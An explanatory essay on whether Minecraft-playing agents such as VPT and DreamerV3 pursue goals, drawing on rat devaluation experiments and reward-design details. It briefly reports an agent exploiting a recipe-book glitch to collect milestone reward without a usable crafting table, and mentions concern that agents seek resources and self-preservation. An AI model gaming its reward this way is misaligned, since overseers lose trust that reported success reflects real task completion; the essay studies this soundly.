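# Minecraft-playing agents as tests of long-horizon, open-ended goal pursuit

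## The diamond task and what would count as pursuing a goal

Minecraft is a video game in which players break blocks in a three-dimensional world and make things from the materials. They choose their own aims, such as building castles, keeping farms or looking for caves. Since 2022, researchers have trained neural networks that play well enough to obtain diamonds, a rare material that takes a long series of gathering and crafting steps to reach. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) reported the first network to craft a diamond pickaxe, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported an agent, DreamerV3, that found diamonds without learning from human play.

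A person who chopped wood, dug for stone, smelted iron and then tunnelled for a quarter of an hour to find a diamond would plainly be pursuing a goal. The inference is less safe for the trained networks that do this, because a long, orderly series of actions can come about in other ways, and getting the diamond doesn't show which way produced it.

### The game and its technology tree

The diamond experiments use the game's survival mode, in which a player starts with nothing and has to gather or craft every item. The game generates a new world at random for each attempt, so a memorised series of key presses is useless. Each world contains biomes, such as forest, desert, swamp and ocean, which differ in climate, terrain and plants. A player who starts in a forest can reach a tree in seconds, while one who starts in a desert may have to walk a long way, and neither knows where the iron and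 diamonds are.

Survival mode is also dangerous. Monsters come out at night, there is lava underground, and a player can fall, drown or lose a fight. A player who dies drops everything and reappears near the original starting point, in the same world. Baker and colleagues kept that rule for their agents, while Hafner and colleagues ended the attempt when the agent died.

In Minecraft, each tool is needed to get the materials for the next, so items become obtainable in a certain order, called the technology tree. The branch that leads to a diamond pickaxe runs as follows.

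| Item | What it takes | Why later steps need it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Bare hands and about three seconds of hitting a tree | Planks come only from logs |
| Planks and sticks | Logs | Every pickaxe has a handle of two sticks |
| Crafting table | Four planks | A player's own crafting grid has two rows of two squares; a pickaxe needs the table's three rows of three |
| Wooden pickaxe | Three planks, two sticks, crafting table | A bare hand can break rock but gets nothing from it; this tool gets cobblestone |
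| Stone pickaxe | Three cobblestones, two sticks, crafting table | A wooden pickaxe destroys iron ore without yielding any |
| Furnace | Eight cobblestones, crafting table | Iron ore is useless until the player smelts it |
| Three iron ingots | Three pieces of iron ore, furnace, fuel | They form the head of the next pickaxe |
| Iron pickaxe | Three ingots, two sticks, crafting table | Any weaker tool destroys diamond ore without yielding a diamond |
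| Diamond pickaxe | Three diamonds, two sticks, crafting table | The end of this branch |

Baker and colleagues hired proficient players and timed them. The median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds, or about 970 actions at the game's rate of 20 actions a second, and stone tools after 2.3 minutes. The diamond pickaxe took more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, and players often took over 10,000 of those actions between making the iron pickaxe and finding the first diamond.

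The order is partly flexible, so a player can build the furnace before or after the stone pickaxe. Sometimes the quickest way to get one item makes the next one harder to get. Baker and colleagues give the example of a player who has just made a wooden pickaxe. Digging straight down is the fastest way to get cobblestone, but it leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the player needs the table to make a stone pickaxe. A player who is planning for the stone pickaxe picks up the table first.

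### How a network learns to play

A policy is the trained network that turns what an agent observes into its next action. In VPT, the observation is the picture on the screen, and the actions are key presses and mouse movements. In this literature, "agent" usually just means whatever plays the game, and it has that meaning here except where a stricter definition comes up.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the actions human players took. Given recorded play up to some moment, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, and training raises the probability of the action the person chose. Training does not score success. If people usually make planks after cutting down a tree, the policy learns to do the same.

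Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to obtain more reward, a number that the designers attach to certain events in the game. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would very rarely receive any reward, so designers commonly add milestone rewards, one for each intermediate item. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor (a number just below 1) once for every step of delay.

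A world model is a network that predicts what will be observed and rewarded after given actions. DreamerV3 uses one to generate imagined stretches of play for training. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and the policy (which Hafner and colleagues call the actor) learns from both the imagined play and these estimates. During real play the policy picks actions directly, without using the world model to compare possible futures, so having a world model does not by itself show that the agent plans as it plays.

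### Three readings of a successful chain

Suppose a network starts by collecting logs and eventually obtains a diamond in a world it has never seen. It may have done so by flexible subgoal pursuit, choosing the intermediate steps because they lead to the diamond. Such an agent changes its steps when they no longer lead there.

The agent may instead have run through a learned routine. Seeing a tree while its inventory is empty triggers hitting the tree, having logs triggers making planks, and so on, with each behaviour producing the situation that triggers the next. The network need not contain anything that connects the wood to the diamond. The sign of a routine is that the agent keeps following it in familiar surroundings even when it no longer helps to get the diamond.

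The order of the steps may instead be supplied structure, meaning that it comes from the designers' rewards, demonstrations, prompts or interface. The VPT rewards are a clear case. Baker and colleagues worked backward from the diamond pickaxe through the technology tree, adding a reward for each prerequisite. On this reading, the researchers did the means-end reasoning. Supplied structure is a claim about where the order came from, so it is compatible with either of the other readings. An agent could learn the order from milestone rewards and later use it flexibly, as a child can learn a recipe by rote and later work out what to do when there are no eggs.

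Researchers rarely state any of these readings as their position. Hafner and colleagues write that the diamond problem requires "farsighted strategies", which describes the task and what the learner must discover. A policy could fit that description under any of the three readings.

The differences appear when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent is deep underground, digging for diamonds, when its iron pickaxe drops into lava. It still has a stone pickaxe, some sticks, a crafting table, a furnace with fuel and a little iron ore. If the agent pursues subgoals flexibly, it should stop digging for diamonds, smelt the ore and make another iron pickaxe. If it has too little ore, it should look for more with the stone pickaxe and leave any diamond ore it finds until it has an iron one. If the agent follows a learned routine, it should keep digging with whatever is in its hand, because the tunnel,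 grey rock and depth that trigger digging haven't changed, and it should break any diamond ore it reaches without getting a diamond.

When training supplies some of the structure of a task, interpreting the agent's behavior requires looking at that training. VPT's reward covered only one iron pickaxe per attempt, so making a replacement earned nothing in itself. An agent that had learned only to collect milestone rewards should not make a second pickaxe. An agent should make one only if the diamond reward was strong enough during training to reinforce the crafting that led to the diamonds, or if human players had shown it how.

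Losing one tool and keeping the rest distinguishes flexible pursuit from following a routine better than losing everything does. If the same agent had died, it would have reappeared on the surface with no items, perhaps near trees. That closely resembles the start of a new game, so a routine for starting new games would send it to chop wood, just as flexible pursuit would.

The diamond task bears on a wider dispute about whether ordinary machine learning produces goal-directed systems by default, without anyone setting out to build a planner. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for concern about such systems: their behaviour can become pathological in conditions the designers did not foresee, and systems with very different goals may all seek resources and self-preservation, since those help with almost any goal. Minecraft has a harmless version of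 the second pattern, because wood, iron and staying alive are useful for nearly everything in the game. If the diamond agents do pursue subgoals flexibly, then imitation and reward were enough to produce that capacity in at least one setting. If they follow fixed routines, or complete the chain of subgoals only where designers have marked out the steps, then long competent performance is poor evidence of a goal, in Minecraft and probably elsewhere. Results from one game and a few training methods cannot settle the wider dispute, but they can show that some of the arguments in it are bad.

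### Goals and habits in rats

Psychologists had the same difficulty with rats. When pressing a lever delivers food, a rat may press it because pressing brings food or because the sight of the lever triggers the pressing. The two look identical in ordinary conditions, but Anthony Dickinson and his co-workers developed ways to tell them apart.

One way is to spoil the outcome. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the original experiment, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then made one group ill with lithium chloride injections whenever it had eaten the pellets, while a comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. Afterwards both groups could press the lever again, but no pellets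 came. The first group pressed less. Withholding the pellets was essential because it prevented the rats from learning during this last phase that pressing now led to something nasty. The drop therefore had to come from combining two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

The other way is to break the link between action and outcome, which psychologists call contingency degradation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review, describes the typical procedure. An animal first learns to press a lever for food, then receives the same food whether it presses or not. The animal presses less, though the food is as good as ever. A rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing in both tests. The two tests match two criteria for goal-directed action that Heyes and Dickinson proposed and that *GOALIATH*, a theoretical paper,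 summarises. The animal must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and it must show some sort of wanting for that outcome.

An animal's result under this method can change with practice. Adams found in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less for spoiled food, while rats that had made 500 went on as before, which suggests that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. More than a million practice games do not show that a Minecraft policy is all habit, though, because the effect of long practice is unreliable even in living creatures. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that failed to induce habits in people through extended training.

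Experiments on sequences of actions are more useful for the diamond task. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a drink of sucrose solution. The next day, rats that had become ill straight after the session performed the second action less than rats that had become ill six hours later, but they performed the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and half of them tasted the sucrose again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less too. The same loss of value can therefore affect actions in a sequence differently, and an early action may persist until the animal experiences the outcome again. Likewise, a Minecraft agent may pursue a goal in only some parts of a sequence. For example, it could adjust its search for diamonds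 to circumstances but chop wood by rote.

### A definition from AI theory

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar idea in artificial intelligence research. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any device built for the purpose, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

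Their worked example has a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and a mouse that tries to go left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. If it does, its choice depends on where the cheese tends to be, as the definition requires. If it still goes right, its earlier success gave the false impression that it was pursuing the cheese.

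The mouse has to know about the change, perhaps through repeated trials, because a change that a system has had no chance to detect cannot count against it.

Under this definition, a trained policy together with its training process is an agent, but the policy alone usually is not, an awkward consequence that Kenton and colleagues accept. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a frozen policy, meaning one tested without further training, will generally go on as before when its actions have new effects, and only retraining would change it. However, VPT and DreamerV3 both have some memory of what has happened during an attempt, and a network with memory could in principle notice a change and respond to it without retraining. Whether a particular network does so has to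 be tested by experiment.

The standard is also fairly low. Kenton and colleagues mention a more demanding account by Richard Ngo, which lists self-awareness, planning and coherence among the requirements for a goal-directed system. An agent could pass every test below and still fall well short of Ngo's requirements.

### Four tests for a Minecraft agent

Spoiling the rat's food changes what is worth getting, and the nearest equivalent in Minecraft is to give the agent a new target. For example, a bucket and an iron pickaxe each take three iron ingots. An agent that can use its knowledge for a new end should follow the familiar steps as far as the ingots and then make the bucket, even if it was never trained to do so. An agent following a fixed routine should make the pickaxe instead. The test requires a way to tell the agent its target, and Baker and colleagues note that they could not ask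 their main models for specific tasks. Researchers would have to retrain such policies, which tests the training process as much as the policy, or use agents that accept instructions.

Changing the game's rules is like breaking the link between lever and food, or moving the mouse's cheese. An experimenter might alter the game so that a wooden pickaxe can mine iron. Once the agent has seen this happen, making a stone pickaxe wastes time, and an agent that makes tools for what they let it obtain should stop making stone pickaxes. The first few attempts are weak evidence, because the agent has not yet had a chance to learn that the rule has changed.

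A setback, such as losing the pickaxe in lava, changes the agent's circumstances but not its target or the game's rules. This is the easiest test to find, because accidents happen in ordinary play and no one has to modify the game. It is also easier to pass without flexibility, because accidents happen in training games too and an agent may have learned a routine for the common ones. Rare or artificial losses are therefore better tests of flexibility.

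Finally, researchers can assign no goal and watch what the agent does. This suits a policy trained only by imitation. If the agent keeps returning to one project after interruptions and collects what the project needs, that is some evidence that a goal organises its behaviour. If it drifts among the activities shown in its training videos, doing each roughly as often as people do, then the demonstrations explain its behaviour. Free play has no criterion for success and is the hardest of the four tests to interpret, because the people in the videos had their own projects, and a good imitation of them will look purposeful for a while.

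In all four tests, an agent can fail because it lacks skill. When Baker and colleagues asked human players to craft a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, though the players certainly had the goal. Similarly, an agent that has lost its pickaxe might set off to replace it but fail to use the furnace menu correctly. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, a review of the psychiatric side of this research, describes how goal-directed action can break down in people and animals because they don't know what an action causes, because they don't value the outcome, or because they can't combine that knowledge with the outcome's value. Evaluators can partly address this problem by looking at what the agent attempts as well as what it achieves, and by checking its component skills in normal conditions. If an agent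 makes iron pickaxes in most ordinary games but never makes a second one after a loss, lack of skill doesn't explain the failure.

An agent may also fail to detect the change. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that when experimenters do not devalue an outcome thoroughly enough, goal-directed actions look like habits. The VPT networks receive images of 128 by 128 pixels, close to the lowest resolution at which the menus are legible, so a missing pickaxe may change only a few pixels at the bottom of the picture. Researchers need some evidence that the network could detect the pickaxe's absence before they attribute the digging that follows to a routine.

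## Training experiments: how VPT reached a diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built VPT to play Minecraft through the screen, keyboard and mouse. With those controls, trial and error alone is close to hopeless. Getting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a policy that pressed or released the button at random would succeed about once in 2⁶⁰ (a billion billion) tries. They therefore trained the policy to imitate people first and used reward only in the last stage.

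### From online videos to a policy

People have posted an enormous amount of Minecraft video online, but the videos do not record which keys the player pressed, which behavioural cloning requires. Baker and colleagues paid freelancers $20 an hour to play a modified version of the game that logged every key press and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts the player's action at each frame of a video. This is easier than playing because the network can use later frames as well as earlier ones. For example, if the whole view shifts to the left in the next frame, the player has just moved the mouse to the right. On recordings not used in training, the network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

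The researchers then searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. They discarded footage with presenters' faces, channel logos or other game modes, which left about 70,000 hours. They used the inverse dynamics model to fill in the missing actions, then trained the foundation model on the labelled video by behavioural cloning. When it plays by itself, the model chops down trees and sometimes makes a crafting table, but gets no further along the technology tree.

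For a second round of cloning, the researchers selected videos whose descriptions suggested a new game, with phrases such as "episode 1" or "from scratch", and kept the first five minutes of each, about 3,000 hours in all. The resulting early-game model made the same kinds of items as the foundation model, but more often.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. Each attempt lasted ten minutes, or 12,000 actions. Over six days the agent made about 1.4 million attempts, or more than 26 years of continuous play. The policy went through about 4,000 rounds of updates.

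### What the designers rewarded

OpenAI's announcement says that the researchers rewarded agents for each item in the sequence "to make this task tractable". Baker and colleagues had found the prerequisites by working backward from the pickaxe, and they also listed other items they expected to be useful. Coal is a good furnace fuel and is used to make torches, which light up tunnels and keep monsters from appearing. A few spare logs can replace whatever runs out.

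The VPT researchers sorted the items into four tiers by how late a player usually gets them, with base rewards of 1 for wood and stone items, 2 for items that involve coal, 4 for iron and 8 for diamond. For items that a player needs in bulk, they divided the base reward by the quantity needed. Otherwise, 20 planks would have earned 20 points and the crafting table only 1, and an agent might have kept collecting planks without ever making the table.

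| Item | Quantity that earns reward | Points each | Points for the full quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
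| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | 8 for the first three |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | 8 for the first |

One full chain is worth 40 points: 8 for wood and stone, 4 for coal and torches, 12 for iron and 16 for diamond. An agent can earn 24 points, or 60% of the total, without obtaining a diamond. The quantities also reflect what the agent needs for crafting. Eleven cobblestones, for instance, are exactly enough for a stone pickaxe, which takes three, and a furnace, which takes eight.

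The rules of the game, rather than the table, set most of the order in which items are obtained. But because nearly every prerequisite earns a reward, an agent that only pursued the nearest reward would get most of the way along the technology tree without needing to connect the wood to the diamond.

Pursuing the nearest reward works badly in two places. The first is the long search for a diamond after making the iron pickaxe, which earns nothing until it succeeds. The second comes after making a wooden pickaxe, when the agent can either dig straight down or pick up the crafting table first. Digging earns 1/11 of a point almost at once, for the first cobblestone. The stone pickaxe earns a whole point but requires a table, and making a second table earns nothing because the reward covers only one. Baker and colleagues call the reward deceptive for this reason. Their best agent did learn to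 return to tables it had placed.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores all its skills in the same numerical weights, so training that improves one skill can damage another that the network isn't using. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe. It is a particular risk when a task requires a long chain of skills, because the agent doesn't use the later skills while RL is improving the early ones.

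Baker and colleagues give smelting as their example. The foundation model never completed the whole sequence that ends in smelting iron, but its training videos showed people using furnaces, so it may have been able to smelt if it had ore and a furnace. RL starts much earlier in the sequence. If thousands of updates for collecting wood and making planks erase that ability before the agent first holds iron ore, RL cannot restore it, because RL can only reinforce what an agent sometimes does, and the agent will not smelt by chance.

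Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, observed this forgetting in other settings. In one, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order. The policy could already do the last two jobs before RL started. It lost those skills while learning the first two jobs, then relearned them so slowly that it did no better than a policy trained from scratch. Adding training terms that preserve old skills greatly reduced the forgetting, and with the best of these terms the policy completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts.

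### The KL penalty

VPT's protection against forgetting is a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the policy's action probabilities close to those it had before RL. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced the measure. In any one situation the penalty is

ρ × Σ p(a) ln [ p(a) / q(a) ]

where p(a) is the probability that the policy gave to action a before RL, q(a) is the probability it gives now, and the sum runs over all the actions. The number ρ sets how much the penalty counts against reward.

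Suppose an agent is standing by a tree with some logs, and before RL it would have kept chopping with probability 0.9 and opened its inventory with probability 0.1. If RL changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the sum is about 0.04. If RL changes them to 0.999 and 0.001, the sum is about 0.37, roughly ten times as much. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the policy almost stops doing something it used to do occasionally. An agent has to open its inventory to start crafting, so a policy that stopped opening it while learning to chop would never discover the next reward.

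Most RL of this kind uses an entropy bonus where VPT uses the KL penalty. The bonus rewards a policy for spreading its probability evenly over the available actions, so that it keeps trying new things. This works when random actions occasionally lead to reward, but with a keyboard and mouse in Minecraft they almost never do, as the arithmetic of the single log shows. Baker and colleagues replaced the bonus with the KL penalty so that an agent with no idea which action leads to reward would do what a person would probably do.

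They found that a large ρ prevented the agent from improving and a small one failed to protect its skills, so they started at 0.2 and multiplied by 0.9995 after each round of updates. After 4,000 rounds that gives 0.2 × 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.027, a little over an eighth of the starting value. A longer run would have reduced the penalty to almost nothing, leaving only reward to shape the agent, but the penalty still had some effect when this run ended. When the finished agent does something sensible that earns no reward, the behavior may therefore come from the habits of human players.

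Wołczyk and colleagues found a weakness in this type of penalty when they trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. They began with a policy cloned from a program that plays the game well. RL alone made the policy worse, while RL with a similar KL penalty raised its score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. But the penalty applied only in situations the agent reached during training, and the agent still got worse at a puzzle deep in the dungeon. Cloning the program's recorded play alongside RL preserved that skill better, because the recordings included the puzzle.

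VPT's penalty appears to work the same way, acting on the agent's current play. If so, it should protect the next step in the chain better than distant steps. It also depends on the earlier policy behaving sensibly at the start of the game. In the robot task, a KL penalty didn't help because it made the arm imitate a policy that could do the late jobs but not the early ones. The round of cloning on early-game videos gave VPT early-game skills for the penalty to preserve.

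### Runs with a part missing

Baker and colleagues ran RL with the same list of rewards from three starting points, and ran it once more without the penalty.

| Policy before RL | KL penalty | Furthest progress | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No; entropy bonus instead | Occasional sticks, no reliable logs | Almost none |
| Early-game model | No | Logs, planks, sticks, crafting tables | Low |
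| Foundation model | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces | About 13 |
| Early-game model | Yes | Diamond pickaxe | About 25 |

The agent that began with random weights got its few sticks by breaking leaves, which sometimes drop them. It was trained with the full table of milestone rewards but did not learn from them, so the rewards alone are not enough to teach the steps to a diamond pickaxe, at least with these controls and this amount of training.

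Without the penalty, the early-game model learned to obtain only the four items it could already make before RL, and progress stopped after about 100,000 attempts. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model lost the skill of making a wooden pickaxe while it was getting better at obtaining logs and planks. That is likely, but the run does not establish it. The penalty steers exploration as well as preserving old skills, and according to the published settings this run had no entropy bonus to encourage exploration in its place. The agent may instead have stopped trying anything beyond the four items. The researchers also had to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, because at the usual rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. They tried five rates and reported the best, so the difference in learning rate favoured the run without the penalty.

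Other work supports the general point. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) describes a separate project that used RL to train versions of VPT to collect single items. The researchers also replaced the entropy term with a shrinking KL penalty, and the penalty proved important even though they left most of VPT's weights unchanged. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between a trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model has forgotten.

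Models can still forget skills during RL, and a KL penalty only partly prevents this. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found that language models lose abilities during RL even when the set of problems never changes. On one type of arithmetic puzzle, a model stopped producing correct answers to some it had once solved, which left RL with nothing to reinforce, and it finished at 31.8% correct. When the researchers saved the model's past successes and trained it on them again, it reached 58.6%. They point out that a KL penalty tied to the original model can preserve only what that model could already do, and in their mathematics experiments it allowed more forgetting than retraining on successes did. VPT's penalty has the same limit, because it could preserve behavior learned from the people in the videos but had no special way to preserve what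 the agent discovered for itself.

The foundation model's run shows how much the results depended on which videos the policy had imitated. With the penalty in place and the same rewards, it learned to mine iron ore and craft a furnace but never learned to smelt the ore. Its score of about 13 fits this, since the wood, stone and iron ore rewards total 12 points. Baker and colleagues suggest that the model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the materials, for RL to reinforce the behavior. It may also have had some ability to smelt at first but lost it before finding any ore.

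In preliminary experiments with somewhat different settings, the researchers also tried a model trained to imitate recordings of the freelancers building houses. It learned faster than the early-game model at first but fell behind after about 800,000 attempts. They chose the early-game model for the main run because it was more likely to go on from crafting a furnace to smelting iron.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of stories about AI systems that surprised their makers, gives a different reason for the foundation model's trouble, a glitch in the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't crafted it and can't use it. The reward function still counted it. According to this account, the agent that started from the foundation model learned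 to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, and then had no real table on which to make a pickaxe. The agent that started from the early-game model didn't do this, perhaps because it already had a strong habit of crafting tables properly.

The two accounts conflict. Dharna and colleagues say that the foundation model's run failed to learn even the steps before a pickaxe, but the 2022 results show it collecting iron ore, which can't be crafted and has to be mined with a working stone pickaxe. The glitch may have dominated a different run. Either way, the story illustrates how a milestone reward can teach an agent to get an item without learning to use it. The agent was rewarded for having a table, even one that it couldn't put down and so couldn't use to make a pickaxe.

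Baker and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost. They argue that results of this kind of training usually vary little from run to run. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between an agent with four items and one with diamonds, but it could more plausibly explain exactly where a run got stuck, because getting past the furnace may depend on a few lucky early successes at smelting.

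### Success compared with human players

The freelancers' stated goal was also the diamond pickaxe. The figures for both groups show how many attempts produced each item within ten minutes.

| Item | VPT's best agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues describe the agent as human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. This is a fair description, though the human players had 20 minutes and so had less reason to hurry. Earlier systems had found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute attempts, with simplified controls. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran the published version of the agent and saw rates similar to those Baker and colleagues reported. The agent also behaved very consistently, going to the nearest tree, chopping four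 logs and then continuing through the later steps in the chain.

About a quarter of the attempts that reached an iron pickaxe went on to find a diamond, both for the agent and for people. But once they had found a diamond, people went on to make a diamond pickaxe in four out of five attempts, compared with about one in eight for the agent.

The average reward of 25 suggests that the agent fairly often had the three diamonds needed for a diamond pickaxe but did not make one. All the rewards before the first diamond total 24 points, and up to a fifth of attempts never earned the 4 points for an iron pickaxe, so diamonds and diamond pickaxes must have contributed nearly 2 points per attempt. Only about one attempt in five found any diamonds, so those attempts yielded roughly three diamonds each on average, and probably more, because few attempts would have earned every earlier point. This is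 a rough calculation from rounded figures, and a few attempts that found many diamonds could have raised the average.

The agent may have run out of time or been far from a crafting table. It had also had little practice at this last step, which it reached in few training attempts. Still, making the pickaxe was worth 8 points, as much as three more diamonds, and people who had been aiming for the pickaxe nearly always made it once they had diamonds. The agent's difficulty here is what we would expect if it had learned each step separately, from that step's own reward and practice, though a lack of skill would look the same.

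The same training narrowed what the agent does. *GROOT* (2023), which compared several Minecraft agents, reports that the RL-trained VPT had "lost the capability of most tasks outside diamond mining path", and that the early-game model was better at exploring. The KL penalty had evidently preserved few skills beyond those that lead to diamonds. However, the agent may still have been capable of other tasks. It can't take instructions, so it would fail the same tests if it knew how to do them but always went for diamonds.

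### How much of the chain the designers supplied

In some details of its play, the agent seems to collect rewarded items without regard to their use. Baker and colleagues rewarded torches because light makes mining safer, but the agent rarely placed any. They rewarded coal partly as a fuel, but the agent rarely burned it when smelting. It also seldom gathered the spare logs. However, the researchers chose these items because they expected them to help, and they may have been wrong for a ten-minute episode. An agent pursuing diamonds might skip the torches because placing them takes time. Nobody has reported whether torches would have improved its chances.

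The agent's use of fuel seems more flexible. When it moved on to iron tools, it sometimes burned its old wooden pickaxe to smelt the iron. This saves other fuel, and the wooden pickaxe has little other use once the agent has a stone one. The agent earns a point for first obtaining a wooden pickaxe but nothing for burning it. It could also have copied the habit from experienced players, or learned it by putting whatever it had into the furnace. To distinguish flexible behavior from habit, an experimenter could take away the stone pickaxe just before smelting and see whether the agent still burns the wooden one.

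The strongest defence of the agent is that the rewards specify which items to get but not how to get them. To make an iron ingot, the agent had to find ore underground, open a furnace, drag the ore to one square and some fuel to another, and wait, all from a small picture in a world it had never seen. The run from random weights confirms that the rewards alone did not supply these abilities. Before RL, the foundation model did not get past a crafting table, which shows that imitation hadn't assembled the full chain of steps either and that RL added a great deal.

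This answers the objection that the designers did the agent's work for it, but it doesn't explain why the agent pursues one item after another. The designers listed the items and gave later ones higher rewards, the game's rules fixed most of the order, and the people in the videos had shown the sequence of early steps, so the agent rarely had to decide what to do next. The clearest cases where it did were returning to the crafting table, which it learned to do despite the reward, and making a pickaxe from the diamonds it had collected, which it usually failed to do.

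A more informative experiment would have kept the videos and the penalty but rewarded only the diamond pickaxe, or left the furnace and the ingots off the list of rewarded items. An agent that kept making furnaces without a reward for them would have had to learn their value from what they led to. Baker and colleagues report no such run. It would very probably have failed for lack of any reward to learn from, since the success rate was 2.5% even with every milestone rewarded.

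## Training experiments: how Dreamer collected diamonds

When Baker and colleagues started VPT from random weights, the agent learned almost nothing, even with a reward for every milestone. DreamerV3 also started from random weights but found diamonds without any recordings of human play. It did better partly because its learning algorithm uses a world model to learn more from each hour in the game, and partly because its controls were easier. DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, returned to the ordinary keyboard and mouse but learned entirely from recorded human play.

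### Learning from imagined play

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Dreamer paper, describes three networks that train at the same time: the world model, the critic and the actor. All three learn from stored recordings of the agent's own play, which the agent adds to as it keeps playing.

At each step, the world model compresses the picture and the other inputs into a short code, z. It also carries a memory, h, which it updates from the previous memory, the previous code and the previous action, a:

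hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The model predicts the next code from the memory alone, before the next picture arrives. It uses the memory and the code together to predict the reward and whether the attempt will continue, and to reconstruct the original inputs. Training reduces the errors in all of these. Hafner and colleagues tried blocking different training signals on a set of 14 tasks and found that performance depended mainly on the reconstruction, and less on the signals from reward. The model therefore seems to learn mostly how a game behaves, whether or not a given event earns a reward.

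The model can predict the next code without a picture, so it can simulate play without running the game. Each simulation starts from a moment in the stored recordings. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the resulting code and reward, the actor chooses again, and so on. Hafner and colleagues made each simulation 15 steps long, which is three-quarters of a second of Minecraft.

That is far too short for an agent digging towards iron to imagine the pickaxe it will make. The critic fills the gap by estimating, for any situation, the discounted reward that will follow if the actor carries on as it does now. Its training target at each imagined step is

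Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

where r is the predicted reward, c is 1 if the attempt continues and 0 if it ends, v is the critic's own estimate, and γ is the discount factor, 0.997. The number λ, which is 0.95, sets how much the target relies on the rest of the imagined stretch and how much on the critic's estimate. At the final step, the target is simply the critic's estimate.

With repeated training, these estimates spread backwards from the reward. Suppose an agent with an iron pickaxe happens to mine a diamond. The critic first learns that facing diamond ore with that pickaxe is worth nearly a full reward. Imagined sequences that end in front of the ore then raise the estimates for the moments before, and further training extends this to earlier steps. Holding three iron ingots can eventually gain value because it tends to lead to a pickaxe and then to diamonds.

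The actor learns from the same imagined stretches. An action becomes more probable if the return after it was higher than the critic's estimate, and less probable if the return was lower. The actor also gets a small entropy bonus for varying its actions. Baker and colleagues used a KL penalty instead of such a bonus.

None of this imagining takes place while the agent plays. Dreamer selects actions, in Hafner and colleagues' words, "by sampling from the actor network without lookahead". The world model still runs during play, but only to supply the memory and code that the actor takes as inputs. By contrast, MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system for board games and Atari, uses its learned model to plan over possible actions.

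DreamerV3 also does not use its critic or reward predictor to choose actions during play. If an experimenter removed the reward for diamonds after training, a frozen policy would keep mining them, because the change would not appear in its inputs. The policy could still respond to changes that do appear there, such as a missing pickaxe.

### An easier version of the game

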